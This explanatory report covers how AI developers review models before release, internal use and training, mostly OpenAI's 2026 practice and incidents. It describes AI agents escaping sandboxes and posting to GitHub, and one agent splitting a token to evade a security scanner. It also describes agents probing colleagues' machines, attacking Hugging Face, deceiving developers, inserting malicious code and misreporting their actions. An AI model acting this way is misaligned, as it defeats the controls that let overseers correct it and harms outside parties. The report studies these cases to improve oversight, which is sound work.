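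OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate structure, writes that this committee "supposedly" has the power to halt a release.

OpenAI published Astra's system card on the day of release, so outsiders could check the company's reasoning only after the decision. OpenAI has since revised the card several times. On 9 September the company explained more clearly which alignment tests it had built after training and added warnings about what they could prove. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a health test that staff had set up wrongly. This error is unlikely to have affected a decision about cybersecurity, but it shows that a company can approve a release while some of its published evidence is wrong.

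### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI's release reviews were less formal when it developed GPT-4. Microsoft, its main investor, could put OpenAI's models into its own products, so the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release.

In 2022, Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 quietly on Bing users in India without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. The claim comes from a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, as summarised in Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. On this account, the board had no practical way to stop one of the two companies that had created it.

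Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, described the incident in court in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, Campbell testified that the model did not pose a huge risk, but that the company needed to "set strong precedents" before the technology became more powerful. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she also agreed that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI, though she called this a "speculative opinion".

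*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts that in winter 2022 Altman told OpenAI's board of directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman had also not told the directors about the test in India. The directors could not oversee the safety board properly if they relied on the chief executive to report its decisions.

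The clearest first-hand account of an attempt to skip the review comes from Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, and concerns a later model. In a sworn deposition that the court saw in May 2026, she said Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she said "no". *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, citing the New Yorker, and adds that Murati had compared Altman's account with that of Jason Kwon, who ran the legal department, and found what she called a "misalignment" between them. According to AI Directory, she sent the model through the board anyway.

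There is a reasonable case for exempting some models. GPT-4 Turbo was a revision of GPT-4, and a company that repeats a full review for every revision may spend a lot of time and learn little. Campbell's view that the India test posed no great danger similarly supports the argument that the review was out of proportion to the risk. Murati's testimony is also one person's account of a conversation, and Altman may have misunderstood the legal advice.

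If a review no longer suits a product, the company can openly change its rules and explain why before the product is due for review. In the India case, Microsoft reportedly went ahead without clearance. In Murati's account, the exemption depended on legal advice that the head of the legal department did not confirm. Even if both models were safe, neither case shows a company deciding, based on evidence, that a review was unnecessary.

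### The version tested and the version shipped

A developer can complete every step of a review on a version of a model that differs from the one customers get. For example, when OpenAI released the full o1 model in December 2024, it had run some of its tests for dangerous abilities on an earlier snapshot. On some of those tests, the snapshot scored lower than o1-preview, a less advanced version that OpenAI had released in September.

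Testing a snapshot lets staff start before training ends, and they may need that time to do the tests well. With o1, however, a low score might have meant only that the snapshot lacked a dangerous ability, and the finished model could still have had it. This was a serious possibility because an older model had done better on some of the tests, and testing the final version was the direct way to find out.

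When the tested version of a model differs from the shipped one, the test can overstate or understate the risk. OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks without production filters, so customers got a better protected system than the one it tested. Tests on an early snapshot usually understate the risk, because more training tends to add ability. A reader of a system card therefore needs to know which version the staff tested, which safeguards were on, and how much time and computing power the model could use.

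A product can also change while its model stays the same. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI added a section to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Tests of Astra in short conversations would not be enough to establish how it behaves as an always-on agent.

### Testing the final model or testing early

A company can avoid the problem with o1 by testing the final model and delaying the release until the results are in. Or it can test an earlier snapshot and leave a safety buffer by setting the warning threshold well below the dangerous level.

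In a hypothetical example, a company considers a model dangerous if it can solve 80 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and the tests take 30 days. Staff who test the final model might set the warning threshold at 75 percent in case the tests don't reveal its full ability. The company then has to wait 30 days for the results before releasing the model.

If a company tests a snapshot 30 days before training ends, it must allow for improvement during those 30 days. If the alarm for the finished model is set at 75 percent and the company expects a gain of at most 15 percentage points, it sets the alarm for the snapshot at 60 percent. A snapshot that scores 50 percent passes, and the company can release the finished model at once. A snapshot that scores 65 percent sets off the alarm, even though the finished model might reach only 70 percent and pass a test after training. The company then has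 to add safeguards it may not need, or test again and accept the delay.

Early testing therefore has the fewest drawbacks when a model is far from dangerous. Close to the threshold, it causes more false alarms. It can also fail badly if staff underestimate how much the model will improve after the test. If they expect a gain of at most 15 points and the model gains 25, a snapshot that passed with 58 percent becomes a dangerous model with 83 percent, and nobody tests it again before release.

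The two methods work well together. Early tests give staff time to find and fix problems, and a shorter set of tests on the final version checks that the fixes worked and that nothing important has changed. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* includes OpenAI's account of early testing for GPT-4o, in which more than 100 outside testers received various snapshots of the model over several months before launch. The complaints about rushed testing concerned a separate protocol for catastrophic risks, so they don't contradict this account. For Astra, OpenAI also repeated jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to make sure they no longer worked.

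A buffer is much less useful for alignment than for capability. Capability usually grows with training, so staff can try to estimate how much a model will gain in a month. A tendency to deceive users may rise or fall as a model becomes more capable, so staff have to test for it in the version they plan to release.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. The model could carry out more complex tasks with less human help. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar' for Safety*).

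Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the reasons. *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported the actions it had taken. GPT-6 Astra's good results had not carried over to the next version. The combination is worrying because users are less able to notice and correct a model that exceeds its authority if it also misreports its actions.

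The decision was commercially costly. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that it came a day before DevDay, OpenAI's conference for software developers, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson expected sceptics to call it a publicity stunt, but also saw signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. Since OpenAI lost a product just before a major event, the simpler explanation is that the tests found a problem and its leaders acted on it.

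Jackson objects that a private company should not make this decision alone. A competitor with the same test results might release its model, especially if it is behind and wants to catch up. Jackson wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. That would protect the public from a company with lower standards, although governments would face the same difficulties in testing models.

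GPT-6 Astra shows how much a review's outcome depends on the choice of tests. The model had passed OpenAI's review less than four weeks before the company shelved its successor. On the day OpenAI shelved the successor, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its own results for GPT-6 Astra. Jackson reports that in simulations the model carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive software developers and inserted malicious code into open-source projects. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment testing, pointed out that it also attacked targets it had stated were real.

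OpenAI's tests had found GPT-6 Astra better behaved than Sol. The institute put the model in different situations, so its results and OpenAI's can both be correct. But the institute published its findings after customers had been using the model for weeks, too late to inform the decision to release it.

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it said it would still use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the failures. This is reasonable because later training may correct the behaviour. It also means that the release decision kept the model from customers but did not settle how OpenAI's own staff could use it.

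## Review before employees use a model

Employees may use a model for months before its public release, if it is released at all. According to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, Anthropic's staff got access to Claude Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws, on 24 February 2026. Four months later, Anthropic had not released it to the public. A company that reviews models only at release has no checkpoint during this internal use.

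### What counts as internal deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, an Apollo Research report (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Under that definition, a researcher who types questions into a sealed-off model has deployed it. A narrower definition is more useful for placing a checkpoint: internal deployment begins when the laboratory's own staff or systems use a model for real work outside a contained research setting.

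A researcher who queries a contained model is still doing research, even if the answers are valuable, because the model cannot act on anything outside its environment. This changes if the researcher takes a program the model wrote and runs it on the company's servers, because the program is then outside containment, even though the model is still contained.

A coding agent with access to the company's source code counts as internally deployed as soon as one person uses it. AI News' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes internal coding agents as high-risk because they can inspect the company's safeguards and might influence how later systems behave. The number of users is a poor guide to the danger. One engineer's agent that can change shared code may affect every product built from that code, which exposes the company to much more risk than a thousand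 employees asking a chatbot without tools to summarise documents.

The hardest case is a model that helps train its successor. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September the company had a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a model might stay in a sealed environment, writing practice problems for the next model and grading the answers. It couldn't reach the internet or the company's code, but its mistakes and biases could still shape the successor. This is real work with effects outside the sealed environment, so it should count as deployment, but a review triggered only by wider access would not cover it.

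### The argument that release is too late

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, starts with how ordinary products are tested. Manufacturers crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards before selling them, and that timing makes sense because the main danger is to the customer.

METR also argues that a powerful AI model can endanger people who never use it. Before a release review, someone can steal the model, employees can misuse it, or the model itself can take harmful actions. METR points out that researchers who study dangerous pathogens need strict security long before anyone deploys a product.

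The argument is sound, but even a review before staff use can come too late to prevent theft. METR notes that withdrawing a model from users ends the risk of misuse through that service, but the weights can still be stolen for as long as the company holds them without adequate protection. The remedy is to secure the weights before training a more powerful model. To address employee misuse and misbehaving agents, METR recommends, at minimum, testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It still considers testing before release likely to be necessary.

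Stix and colleagues also argue that companies may prefer to keep their best models to themselves. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a company that uses its model to automate their work can pull ahead of its competitors. If the company never releases the model, a release review never happens. This was largely a forecast in April 2025, but OpenAI had no plans to release the model that did most of the hacking in the Hugging Face incident.

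Their other premise is that a model can be more dangerous inside the company than outside it. Employees may use a version with fewer safeguards and wider permissions, and may apply it to AI research. Stix and colleagues are especially worried about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A scheming model that did AI research could gain access to more resources and influence the next generation of models without anyone noticing. They also warn that a company could gain great power through secret research progress before governments could respond.

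The evidence for the scheming scenario is weaker than the evidence for the rest of the argument. In the failures OpenAI has described from staff use, a model broke rules to finish tasks people had given it, and in one case it explained openly what it was doing. But the case for an early review doesn't depend on scheming, because a model that breaks rules just to finish a task can do serious damage if it has access to the company's systems.

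Stix and colleagues recommend testing for scheming before internal use, limiting access according to need, and creating two new bodies to supervise internal deployment. They also recommend that companies write a system card before internal deployment and share it with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. Sharing it with agencies would let people outside the company question the evidence before the company starts using the model.

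### Objections to an earlier review

The most obvious objection is that a review slows research. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, and a new model would make each of them 10 percent more productive. Each day they wait for it, the company loses the equivalent of 100 researcher-days, so a ten-day review loses one day of the whole department's work. If the new model would double everyone's output, the same review loses ten days of the department's work. Pressure to skip the review is therefore greatest for the most useful models, which are often the ones that most need it.

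A company can reduce the disruption from a review by starting the tests before training ends and letting staff keep using the old model until the review is finished. It should also consider the time lost to failures. OpenAI's pause after a containment failure in September 2026 lasted 11 days, slightly longer than the review in this example.

Reviews are also only part of the expense. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* predicts that using 20 percent more computing power during development will reduce profit margins and make it harder for new companies to compete. That extra cost comes mostly from continuous monitoring, which a company would have to pay for even if the review took no time.

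Another objection is that the safeguards are not ready when employees first use a model. Developers often finish training the model to refuse harmful requests, and tuning the filters around it, shortly before release. If they had to finish this work before any employee could use the model, they would not have the experience from internal use that helps them build good safeguards.

This is a good reason not to demand a full release review at this stage, but staff use needs somewhat different protections. A company can restrict which files an agent may change, record what it does and require a person to approve risky actions before the public version is finished. A model without even these protections isn't ready for ordinary work.

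Companies can also argue that misuse is less likely among employees than among millions of customers, because employees are a small group that the company has vetted, can identify and can dismiss for breaking the rules. But one malicious employee may be enough to cause harm, and employees often have access to systems that customers never see. More importantly, vetting employees doesn't show that the model is safe. An honest employee can give an agent a harmless task, and the agent may still do something harmful to complete it.

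### The cost of delaying only the public release

A company might respond by making its release review stricter and leaving staff use alone. AI Futures Notes argues that this could do more harm than good.

The argument for reviewing a model before employees use it is that a new model used for AI research helps build a more capable successor. If the first model has bad goals, or serves the aims of a few people, the successor may inherit them. By the time the successor reaches a release review, it may be able to fake good behaviour, or it may be so useful that competition makes withholding it unrealistic. The best time to intervene is therefore before the first model begins doing research.

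A delay that applies only to the public widens the gap between the models employees can use and those the public can use. Suppose a company finishes a new model every two months, gives it to employees at once, and spends six months reviewing it for release. When the public gets the first model, employees are already starting on the fourth. If the company instead did the six-month review before employees used the model, then released it to both groups at once, there would be no gap.

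The author thinks a wide gap leaves society less able to understand what is coming, concentrates power in the company, and keeps better models from outside safety researchers. The author recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal deployment.

Misuse is a strong counterargument, and the author accepts that delaying release probably reduces it in the short term. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser, and could write working attacks for as little as $50 a run. The author would still have released Mythos soon after training, because it did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. That threshold is too high, because giving software makers a few weeks to fix serious flaws can be worthwhile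 even if nobody could use those flaws to cause a global catastrophe.

The author considers faster AI research by competitors "plausibly the biggest downside" of public release. Competitors can use a released model to automate their research or train their own models on its output. The author guesses that the benefits of release outweigh this downside but is far from confident.

The argument is most convincing as a case for testing earlier. In a footnote, the author goes further and suggests that companies should publicly release models that can nearly automate AI research before using them for that research internally. Reversing the usual order would give outsiders a chance to find problems before the model could influence its successor, but it would also give malicious users access sooner.

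### What companies said they did

For its *AI Safety Index* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked eight companies about internal deployment. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied, but Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not. The survey defined broad internal deployment as many teams having access for normal use, as distinct from "development access" for teams testing or further developing the model.

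OpenAI said outside testers had finished their safety tests after broad internal deployment. Of the other four companies, one said outside tests came before broad internal deployment, and another said the same of all its outside tests for scheming, cyberattacks and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it). Two did not answer. The question covered only outside testers, so OpenAI may have run its own tests before employees got the model.

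The companies also applied different standards. One required the same effort to manage risk for internal and external deployment, while another had no formal requirements for internal deployment. OpenAI pointed to the extra safeguards that its Preparedness Framework requires for Critical models during development. It said it had no Critical models at the time, but it had one, Astra, less than a year later.

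Two companies said they restricted "helpful-only" models, which developers train to comply with requests without the usual refusals. Staff had to show a research need and got access for a limited time. One of the two also kept protections against misuse on for employees, and the other kept records of all internal use for at least 30 days. None of the five companies selected live monitoring or analysis of all internal interactions as a safeguard, although OpenAI only referred back to its previous answer and another company said its safeguards varied by product and type of harm.

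These are companies' own answers to a mostly multiple-choice survey. "The same effort" for internal and external deployment could mean a thorough review of both or a cursory one. The answers still show that companies had no common practice in late 2025, and that a leading company could let many of its teams use a model before outside testers had finished testing it.

The 2026 edition, published in July, covered nine companies and used evidence up to 3 June. Meta replied this time, but Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not reply. The Future of Life Institute told OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment "before broad internal use rather than after".

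Z.ai said in the 2026 survey that it had tested its ability to roll a model back to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, including for its own staff. However, it had not published a safety framework, so the evidence it needs before deploying a model was not public.

### OpenAI's long-running model

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI published an account of its long-running model, detailing the failures that appeared when employees used it. OpenAI had limited use to a small group of employees and monitored what the model did. About two months before publishing the account, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

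In one incident, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. The user had told it to post the results only on the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions said to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions. Its sandbox was supposed to block outside sites, so it spent an hour looking for a flaw in the sandbox, found one and posted the results on GitHub.

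Earlier models had given up at this point. A test that stopped every attempt after half an hour would also have missed the failure, however many times staff ran it. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited the work. The leak did little harm because it exposed only a training technique. If the model had posted confidential code or customer data, closing the page would not have undone the damage.

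In another incident, the model found while working on a problem that other systems had submitted successful answers privately. It tried to retrieve those answers from the system that ran the evaluation. A security scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner did not detect the whole token. It told the user it was doing this to get around the scanner.

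OpenAI's controls had mostly checked one action at a time. Splitting a piece of text in two looks harmless on its own, and its purpose becomes clear only from the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that tracks an entire session. If the monitor detects a possible attempt by the model to evade a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect long sessions.

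Staff turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks. OpenAI found that improving the model's results on tests based on real incidents also made it behave more safely in use. That is encouraging, because a developer can easily train a model to pass a test without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access. When it published its account, it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards for several weeks.

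Some of the "low-severity" cases are less reassuring than the label suggests. In one, the model explored other machines on the company's network without good reason and tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it ran. A review should give weight to what a model tried to do, because a similar attempt may succeed next time.

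In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi praises OpenAI for pausing the model and describing the failures openly, but objects to how it restored access. Zvi argues that OpenAI got better at catching the model's attempts to break rules without removing its motivation to make them, and doubts that forgetting instructions was the real problem. The token incident supports this doubt, since the model wrote that it was evading the restriction. Better memory may help with the Slack incident, where the model had conflicting instructions, but forgetting doesn't explain why a model would knowingly get around a security control.

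OpenAI had a reasonable case for restoring access for a small group under close monitoring, but the evidence would not have justified giving the model to the whole company. Replaying known failures shows whether new safeguards would have caught them. It provides much less evidence about how the model will behave in new situations.

A longer review before staff use would probably not have prevented the original failures if OpenAI had only repeated the same tests, because those tests had gaps that staff use later revealed. But finding gaps this way means letting failures happen, which is acceptable only while the consequences are small. Tests beforehand should therefore rule out the worst outcomes, such as a model that can break out and do serious damage, and a small first group of users can help find other problems. One OpenAI employee, whom Zvi quotes, said the company had taken down a "well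 loved system" even though this slowed internal research. The willingness to do that matters as much as the monitoring, which is useful only if managers act on what it finds.

### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's November 2026 scheme requires a safety review before staff use a model. The scheme combines four protections: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring what it does. 日本時事新聞 explains that the balance between these protections changes from stage to stage.

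| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train, test and use it in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees use it for ordinary work | The model's alignment, automated filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Individuals and organisations use it | The model's alignment, automated filters and investigation of suspicious use |

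OpenAI says that, with current techniques, it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. The review before staff use is therefore difficult, because it must establish that the model behaves well enough for OpenAI to loosen the containment.

Staff test the new model for specific failures and for how easily monitors can follow its reasoning. They also recreate past Codex sessions to see how the model tends to behave in realistic tasks.

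Recreating real sessions addresses one weakness of the tests the long-running model had passed, because the recreated tasks resemble what employees do. But old sessions reflect what people asked older models to do. If a new model can work for days where its predecessor worked for an hour, employees will give it tasks that the records don't contain. Starting with a small group of employees would therefore still be useful.

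OpenAI also applies the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons to the internal version as to the public one. This largely addresses the concern that employees will use a less protected model, at least for ordinary work. Employees who use Codex must normally turn on Auto-Review, which checks potentially risky actions and sends them back to the user. OpenAI monitors all use of frontier models at this stage, particularly for attempts to move data out of the company or send confidential information to unauthorised recipients.

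Staff use then provides evidence for the release review. For its most capable models, OpenAI goes back over the warnings that monitors raised during internal deployment and looks for changes in the underlying model's behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) lists this kind of monitoring as a way to measure alignment, alongside fixed tests and adversarial auditing, in which auditors try to provoke bad behaviour.

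OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at each stage, according to 日本時事新聞, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. The word "may" allows for a model to reach employees without the group's review. If the group does object, OpenAI's leaders can overrule it, a power that the Future of Life Institute wants the company to remove. An override at this stage would be harder for outsiders to notice because there is no product launch to draw attention to it.

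### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an analysis of a riskier internal model within 30 days, but employees can use the model before then. The analysis gives the public information it would not otherwise get about unreleased models, though it cannot prevent harm that occurs before it is published. Anthropic can still test a model before employees use it, and a written requirement to do so would make the testing harder to skip when researchers are impatient.

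Google DeepMind's rule on large internal deployments targets the use of AI to do AI research, the danger that most concerns Stix and colleagues. It could miss a model used by a small team with extensive permissions, or one that is dangerous because of its hacking ability but does little to speed up research. OpenAI's scheme covers more because it applies to any frontier model.

Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had implemented everything version 3.1 of its framework required for the risks it had found. The institute's reviewers still could not tell which company body could stop a deployment without its executives' agreement.

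## Review before and during training

A model may have spent months running programs in training before a company decides whether employees may use it. In its statement *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

Developers tested models partway through training before 2026. METR found that safety policies typically schedule evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment. These evaluations mainly help staff judge how dangerous a model would be once people used it. In 2026, several companies discovered that a model could also do harm during development, and OpenAI stopped work twice as a result.

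### Starting, continuing and halting a run

A company can require approval before a training run starts, require it again before the run continues past some point, or let the run go ahead under monitoring that can halt it. The biggest difference is that if nobody acts, a run that needs approval waits, while a monitored run continues.

| Control | If nobody acts | What staff can judge | Main weakness |
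|---|---|---|---|
| Review before a run starts | The run does not start | The tasks, tools, isolation and alarm procedures | The trained model does not exist yet |
| Review before a run continues | The run stays stopped | A snapshot's abilities, and its behaviour so far | The model may already have done harm |
| Monitoring with a halt | The run continues | Actions as they happen | Monitors may miss something, or the halt may fail |

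If a model develops an undesirable behaviour in the third week of a training run, a review before the run cannot reveal it. A review in the fourth week might, but by then the model has had a week to act that way. Monitoring could catch the first instance if the monitors recognise it.

A company can schedule a second review in advance, such as after a quarter of the planned training. An event can also make one necessary, such as an alarm or the discovery of a flaw in the isolation. Both of OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed such events.

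### How training can do harm

During reinforcement learning, many copies of a model attempt tasks at once. If the model has tools, an attempt might involve writing a program, running it, reading the error message and trying again.

These attempts are real actions on real computers. If the isolation has a gap, the model can find it during a task, long before anyone reviews the finished model. The model is also less trustworthy than the one customers will get. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have completed their safety and alignment training.

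The scoring can make matters worse by rewarding a model for breaking rules. OpenAI uses the term "reward hacking" for finding ways to score highly without achieving the intended outcome. Suppose the software scores a model only on whether its answers are correct, and the model gets a correct answer from a source it was not supposed to use. The software gives it full marks and strengthens the behaviour that led there. The company then has an incident to deal with, as it would if an employee's agent had broken the rule, and the model may also have learned to break the rule again.

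The risk of a breakout also grows with the number of attempts in a run. Suppose, with invented figures, that a run contains 10 million attempts and the model tries to get past a restriction in 100 of them, or one in every 100,000. If the isolation stops 99 percent of those tries, one gets through on average, and the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent. Reviewers who tested the same model on 1,000 attempts would have a 99 percent chance of seeing no such behaviour. Because even a careful review can find nothing wrong with a model that later gets past its isolation, a company also needs monitoring after the review.

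### Doing the work before the final run

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues at SaferAI argue in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) that developers should do most of their risk work before the final training run. SaferAI borrows methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

A developer following their method first sets a risk tolerance, the level of risk it commits not to exceed, such as at most a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They think regulators should, in principle, set this level, as aviation regulators do.

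Staff then work out, step by step, how the harm could happen, and use this to choose two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a proxy for danger, such as a model's score on certain hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a proxy for protection, such as how often containment holds under attack. Each risk threshold is paired with a control threshold, so if the model reaches a certain score, containment must reach a certain standard. If the developer cannot meet that standard, it must pause development until it can.

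According to Campos and colleagues, developers can model the risks, choose the thresholds and predict the necessary protections before training. The remaining work, done during training and before deployment, is to measure the risk indicators and carry out open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has thought of.

They say this minimises the burden on the developer. It shortens the delay, though the amount of work may stay the same or even grow. If preparation takes 90 days and measurement takes 20, a developer that starts after training delays its model by 110 days, while one that prepares in the months before training delays it by 20. Some of the preparation will be wasted if the model turns out less capable than expected.

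One objection to reviewing a model before training is that the abilities under review do not exist yet. Campos and colleagues suggest using scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's performance from the amount of training. But Anthropic could not make confident predictions of this kind for its safety buffer, and a smooth average can hide a sudden improvement at one dangerous task. Campos and colleagues also describe a danger that a developer could easily miss. Staff might assume that a model can help with biological weapons only through knowledge it gained in training. Once models can read very long documents, a user can supply the missing knowledge, so staff have to revise the assessment.

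The objection is much stronger against a review of the model than against a review of its surroundings. The sandbox, network rules, monitors and emergency stop all exist before a run starts, so staff can attack them with the best model they already have. Passing these tests is a sensible condition for starting the run, but the tests have to continue during it because the new model may become a better attacker.

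OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports the case for preparing early. The company had to rebuild its research environments while much of its work was halted, and said this caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

### From the July incident to the first pause

Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that thousands of agents found a way out of their sandbox in the July test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and that hundreds took part in the attack. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and moved to shut it down. It has since acknowledged dozens of other incidents in which agents under test took unauthorised actions on the internet. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in some the agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images.

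OpenAI first responded by stopping frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that could run code or reach the internet through tools. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. This was a full checkpoint because each workload stayed stopped until someone approved it.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. During the pause, staff strengthened the research environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses, and extended monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time the company had paused any development over safety concerns.

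On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model that had no part in the July attack, was Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways a model can reach that level. It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

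OpenAI tightened the controls on Astra before it was certain of the model's rating. This was sensible because a model may be able to break out of a weak sandbox even before staff have finished classifying it.

Fortune's account connects the first pause to both the finding about Astra and the July incident. But Kahn reports that OpenAI began the pause in late July. If so, the finding came too late to have caused it, although it may have affected what OpenAI allowed to resume. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI may well have been preparing them before July, but the timing suggests that the incident, rather than any scheduled review, stopped the training.

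The two-week pause had ended by 18 August, but many workloads involving Astra or cybersecurity had not resumed. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment research to the more secure environments first. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run also stayed on hold while smaller runs went ahead.

Starting with small training runs makes sense because a failure is likely to do less damage and staff can still change the plan. But small runs are less likely to reveal behaviour that appears only after long training. If a model learns to evade its monitors only after a million attempts at a task, ten small runs of 100,000 attempts each may never show the problem. The large run therefore still needs reviews during training.

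### The second pause

The next failure came on 20 September, when an agent in training reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network restrictions. It had been learning to search for information using a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet.

OpenAI's safety case for this work assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to the company's incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

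The first assumption was wrong, but the second was right, because the monitors did raise an alarm. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the system meant to stop the run automatically then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours. That is five times the 30 minutes OpenAI had given its staff in August to dismiss an alarm or pause the activity.

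The pause that followed lasted until 1 October and was much broader than the first. It covered all tool use by OpenAI's most capable models, as well as their training and evaluation. Before ending it, OpenAI required staff to confirm that they had closed the gap and then to attack the system again to look for other gaps.

Those conditions turned the pause into a review before continuing. They also show that a safety case can be useful even when it fails. Because OpenAI had written down its assumptions, staff could identify the false one and apply the lesson to other runs that depended on it.

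In October, OpenAI announced that frontier training would have no internet access. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) links the decision to the series of incidents. The September agent was also supposed to be offline, so the announcement matters only if the new isolation is stronger. OpenAI tested the isolation by having its strongest models attack it. The models found ways to escape well-protected virtual machines (simulated computers that keep a program away from the real one), new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. It was far better to find these serious weaknesses in a deliberate test than during a training run.

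### Monitoring rules and what they cost

Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored staff use of frontier models and frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every training run or other job in which a model used tools. The July attack came from an evaluation, which was in neither category.

Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the requirement covers all use with tools, even outside training and evaluation. A model may start a run below Sol's level and pass it a few weeks later, so staff should apply the rule based on how capable they expect the model to become.

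OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging something worrying. In the most serious cases, staff then have another 30 minutes to dismiss the alert or pause the activity, so the model could keep acting for an hour.

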